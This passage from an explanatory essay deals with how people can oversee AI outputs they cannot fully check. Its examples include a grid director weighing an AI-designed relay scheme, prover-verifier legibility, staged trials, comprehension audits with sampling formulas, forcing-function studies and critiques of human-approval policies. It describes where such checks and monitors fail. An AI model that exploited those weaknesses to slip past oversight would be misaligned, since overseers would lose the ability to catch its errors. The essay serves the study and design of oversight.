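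She could instead ask for a scheme with a dozen fixed rules that her engineers can check, and accept that it will perform worse. AI researchers call this loss the "legibility tax". *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. It describes a language model trained to solve school mathematics problems in a form that a weaker model could check. That model got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

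Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how good the check is. Suppose a right answer is worth €1 and a wrong one costs €L. Accepting everything from the 80% model yields 0.8 − 0.2L on average. If an approver catches a share c of the 60% model's wrong answers and rejects no right ones, she gets 0.6 − 0.4(1 − c)L. The checkable model is better when

L × (2c − 1) > 1

If the approver catches every mistake, the checkable model is better when a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. If she catches three-quarters of the mistakes, a mistake has to do more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. If she catches half or fewer, the checkable model is never better, because it makes twice as many mistakes as the other model before any are caught.

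Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. But the models were small and old, and the checker was another AI. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Rewriting also helps only if a checkable argument exists, and there may be none for a scheme that depends on 4,000 settings at once.

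### Starting small

The director could approve the scheme for one district of 200 relays, for two winters, with the old settings ready to reload. Before the trial starts, she would put in writing that crews will go back to the old settings if a backup relay acts before the nearest one, if any breaker takes longer than 0.15 seconds to open, or if a single fault cuts off more than 5,000 customers. An engineer can check all of these without knowing why the settings work together. If she chose the conditions only after something odd happened, everyone who had worked on the trial would have a reason to explain the event away.

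A small trial can miss the faults she fears most. A district of 200 relays contains about 20,000 of the network's 8 million pairs of relays, so the trial would test only 0.25% of them. Distant relays rarely affect each other, but they do in a regional blackout. A trial during two mild winters would also reveal little about ice storms.

The trial is reversible only while the director's engineers can still calculate the old settings by hand. She might therefore add a stopping condition that ends the trial if fewer than three of them can do so.

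### Limiting how much enters review

If reviewers have more work than they can read, an organisation can limit how much reaches them. Naito proposes that patent offices, courts and journals fix the total time their reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. A case counts as finished only after a full review, and cases that don't fit within the hours wait. Managers set the limit by comparing past workloads with past errors and staying below the workload at which errors start to rise.

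Someone still has to decide which submissions go first, and judging their content would use up the time the limit is meant to protect. Naito would use a score based on things anyone can count. A patent application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Applicants whose submissions score above a threshold could still submit, but only after waiting in person at an office that checks their identity. In one of Naito's examples, the wait is up to 16 hours. Naito describes the waiting room only to show that such a system is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands.

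The limit guarantees that reviewers are not overloaded, but the queue can still be long. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage a year, the share that gets reviewed will shrink towards zero. The evidence for the whole design comes from a simulation with assumed growth rates. In the simulation, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, and it usually lost this advantage if applicants learned to get round the score within about six years. Even with the full design, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median run, compared with 82% under hiring and training alone. The nearest real case is the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 limited each author to two submissions a month, though it does not limit their length or complexity.

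A software company has an easier task because it can run fewer agents. The grid director has only one scheme to consider, and her engineers couldn't judge it even if they had a year. A limit would help her if the AI began proposing improvements every month. If she accepted only one new scheme every two years, she could finish each trial before a new version made its results out of date.

### Going ahead and saying so

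Sometimes the best choice is to go ahead with something nobody has evaluated. The director could then sign the form "authorised, not evaluated", and list what her engineers checked, what nobody could check, and who accepted the remaining risk. Her signature would still authorise the work and establish who is responsible for it, but her board would know it wasn't evidence that the scheme is sound. The board might then buy more insurance or pay to keep the old scheme ready.

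The label doesn't stop a bad scheme, though, and if it appears on every form, people will soon ignore it. An expiry date would help. If the authorisation lapses after two years unless the board renews it, someone has to look again at what the company has learned.

### The director's choice in figures

Invented figures show where the best choice changes. As in the earlier examples, a good scheme saves €10 million and a bad one costs €500 million. Let p be the probability that this scheme is bad. In millions of euros, the choices are worth the following on average:

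- **Refuse:** 0, because the old scheme stays.
- **Ask for a simpler scheme:** 4(1 − p) − 0.1 × 500p = 4 − 54p. It saves only €4 million and is just as likely to be bad, but the engineers catch 90% of bad ones and reject no good ones.
- **Start small:** 10(1 − p) − 1 − p(0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 500) = 9 − 222p. The trial costs €1 million. It exposes 60% of bad schemes through a local power cut costing €20 million, and misses the rest.
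- **Approve for the whole network:** 10(1 − p) − 500p = 10 − 510p.

| Probability that the scheme is bad | Refuse | Simpler scheme | Start small | Approve outright | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 | Approve outright |
| 1% | 0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | Start small |
| 2% | 0 | 2.9 | 4.6 | −0.2 | Start small |
| 5% | 0 | 1.3 | −2.1 | −15.5 | Simpler scheme |
| 10% | 0 | −1.4 | −13.2 | −41.0 | Refuse |

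Outright approval is best only if p is below about 0.35%. Starting small is best from 0.35% to about 3%, the simpler scheme from 3% to 7.4%, and refusal above that. To be 95% confident from the AI's record alone that p is below 0.35%, the director would need to see about 860 of its schemes turn out well. For 3% she would need about 100.

These boundaries depend on the checks as much as on the AI. If the bad schemes failed only in ice storms and the trial couldn't expose any of them, it would waste €1 million. If the engineers caught only half of the bad simpler schemes, asking for a simpler scheme would never be the best choice. Before paying for one, the company should estimate that catch rate by planting errors for the engineers to find.

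The boundaries also depend on the costs. If a blackout costs €2 billion once the company counts its customers' losses, the boundaries fall to about 0.08%, 0.8% and 2%. If keeping the old scheme costs €2 million, the simpler scheme is better than refusal until p reaches 11%. The "not evaluated" label costs almost nothing and can be used with a trial or outright approval.

### How much understanding an overseer needs

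The company will face this decision again, and its choices will be worse if its engineers have forgotten how relays work. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least that a person in a given role has to understand for her oversight to be more than a formality. Above this threshold, she can find errors in plausible output, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure when something goes wrong, and recognise when a task should stop or go to someone else. They hold that strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another.

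People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer can forget a language's syntax, for example, but she has to know what the program assumes and how it might fail. The grid director has the last of the three abilities, since she knows the new scheme is beyond her and her staff. Nobody at the company has the other two for that scheme, although the engineers have all three for the old one.

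Lin and colleagues recommend testing people without AI help, for instance by asking programmers to diagnose a planted bug or doctors to review a patient's chart that contains errors. If people do poorly, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the person's role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. They also think accountability should rest with whoever has control. By that standard, a board that installs a scheme its director can't judge should itself be accountable for the scheme.

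Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a certain point. This idea is more useful as a list of things to test than as a threshold, because they have not measured such a collapse and they leave each field to work out its own threshold.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the threshold into a procedure for AI laboratories, with consequences for failing. In a comprehension audit, outside experts choose and study a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The research may include work by hundreds of AI agents. The experts then call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, with too little notice to cram.

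The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the researchers understood when they accepted it.

| Subject of the questions | What the researchers have to show |
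|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the software, and how they did the work | Thorough understanding, including the reasons for important choices and the ways the software can fail |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity, and signs that they considered the results carefully |
| Inner workings of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

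At least one researcher must be able to answer questions about each important point, but no single researcher has to know everything. The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less important part, perhaps because a colleague has left, and must close it by a deadline. The team fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of gaps in an important part.

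After a failure, the team has to stop developing the work, and the laboratory can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. An appeal doesn't lift these restrictions. If the meeting is late, the same restrictions apply until it takes place. If failures recur, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the laboratory has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

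Laboratories produce too much work to audit all of it, so part of the sample should be random. Suppose a share q of all contributions would fail. A random one passes with probability 1 − q, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability D of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n, which gives

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − q)

At a 25% failure rate, the laboratory needs n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = 16.01 audits for a 99% chance of detection. This rounds up to 17, the figure Bodkin and colleagues give. At a 5% failure rate, it needs 90.

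The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the rate of failures they can detect falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 35. Even if auditors recognise every failure they see, most failures will go unaudited. If a quarter of 1,000 contributions would fail, 17 random audits would stop about four of them and miss about 246. The audits mainly show whether a laboratory is losing control of its own research, and they give its staff a reason to keep that control.

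No laboratory has tried these audits yet. The proposed pilot has 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the true failure rate is 10%. If all 22 teams passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues add that a clean result could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were too weak to show that they didn't.

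A team can also pass the audit and still be wrong, because the auditors grade understanding and don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures. The auditors have to be experts themselves. If the grid company held an audit of the new scheme, its engineers would fail immediately, and the director would again have to refuse the scheme or ask for a simpler one. An annual audit of the old scheme would be more useful, because it would show whether the company could still go back to it.

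### Pauses, rotation and practice without AI

Other measures are meant to keep approvers alert and skilled. Mitchell and colleagues collected many of them from research on automation. At high-stakes points, the software could pause and show the approver a question, such as what assumption her approval rests on. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. An approver who misses a planted error could get a rest or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures, but they did not test any on people overseeing AI agents.

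Pauses have the best evidence, though it is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging a draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some about both, and some answered no questions. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that let its staff choose between the two would probably end up with the less effective one. Using both kinds seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have done harm, which is a reason to test a combination of measures before adopting it.

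*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in a harder setting, where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three ways of making them pause and think all failed to reduce the AI's influence on them. Asking about assumptions would still be worthwhile for the grid director, because she can understand the answer. For example, if she learns that the scheme assumes every breaker opens in 0.10 seconds, her engineers can test that in a cold chamber.

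The case for practising without AI rests more on evidence that expertise erodes than on evidence that practice preserves it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites research showing this erosion even in safety-critical work, and concludes that organisations have to invest in long-term training. Engineers who calculate relay settings by hand twice a year will plausibly remember how, but it is much less certain that this would help them find a fault in a very different scheme. The evidence for rotation has a similar gap. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions, which suggests that a change of task might help, but the experiment did not test one.

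### Cost, rivals and good outputs that nobody can follow

One objection to these measures is that they are slow and expensive. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or about 45 and 7 hours respectively per audit, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. A large AI company could easily pay for this, but a small one might struggle to find the auditors at all. Lin and colleagues reply that brief prompts, used only when a task is new, uncertain or important, are often enough, and warn that people will bypass checks that get in their way too often.

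Competition is a more serious problem. A laboratory that halts a release because its staff can't explain it may fall months behind a rival that doesn't require an explanation. Bodkin and colleagues answer that independent auditors and published results would make it harder to weaken the audits quietly, and that a legal requirement on all laboratories would be better still. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But neither has agreed to let evaluators test what its staff understand, so without a law competition remains a problem. It is less of a problem for the grid company, which has no rival in its region.

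The measures could also block good work. If a company required understanding for everything, it would have to reject the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bodkin and colleagues partly avoid this by not asking researchers to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. This makes their audits feasible, but it exempts the part of the work that is most likely to surprise people. A better rule would require understanding only where no other check covers the claim. The company could then accept a proof that software has verified or a drug that has passed its trials, but still require people to understand things like a new way of training a model. Similarly, Bodkin and colleagues would drop the requirement for human oversight if developers had a strong enough case that a system was safe without it.

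### Whether requiring approval can do harm

Ben Green of the University of Michigan objects to the approval step itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to defend or abandon.

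One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it must not change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't make the score accurate.

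Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system made a false match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that even good oversight would have a drawback here, because it would weaken the argument that the police shouldn't use the system at all.

Green would first require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with experiments showing that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide most cases, since too much human involvement could make the results worse.

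The argument is strongest against systems that are unjust or plainly unreliable, and the relay scheme may be neither. An elected council couldn't judge 4,000 relay settings any better than the director can, although it could judge whether the company had tested its safeguards. The argument also doesn't count against the director deciding what the scheme should protect, such as the hospital, because she is good at that.

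But Green is right that those who rely on human oversight should have to show that it works. Before the grid company tells its regulator that a human approves every scheme, it should have evidence that the approver rejects bad schemes more often than good ones. If she has caught none of ten altered schemes, the company should stop listing her signature as a technical safeguard and explain what it relies on instead.
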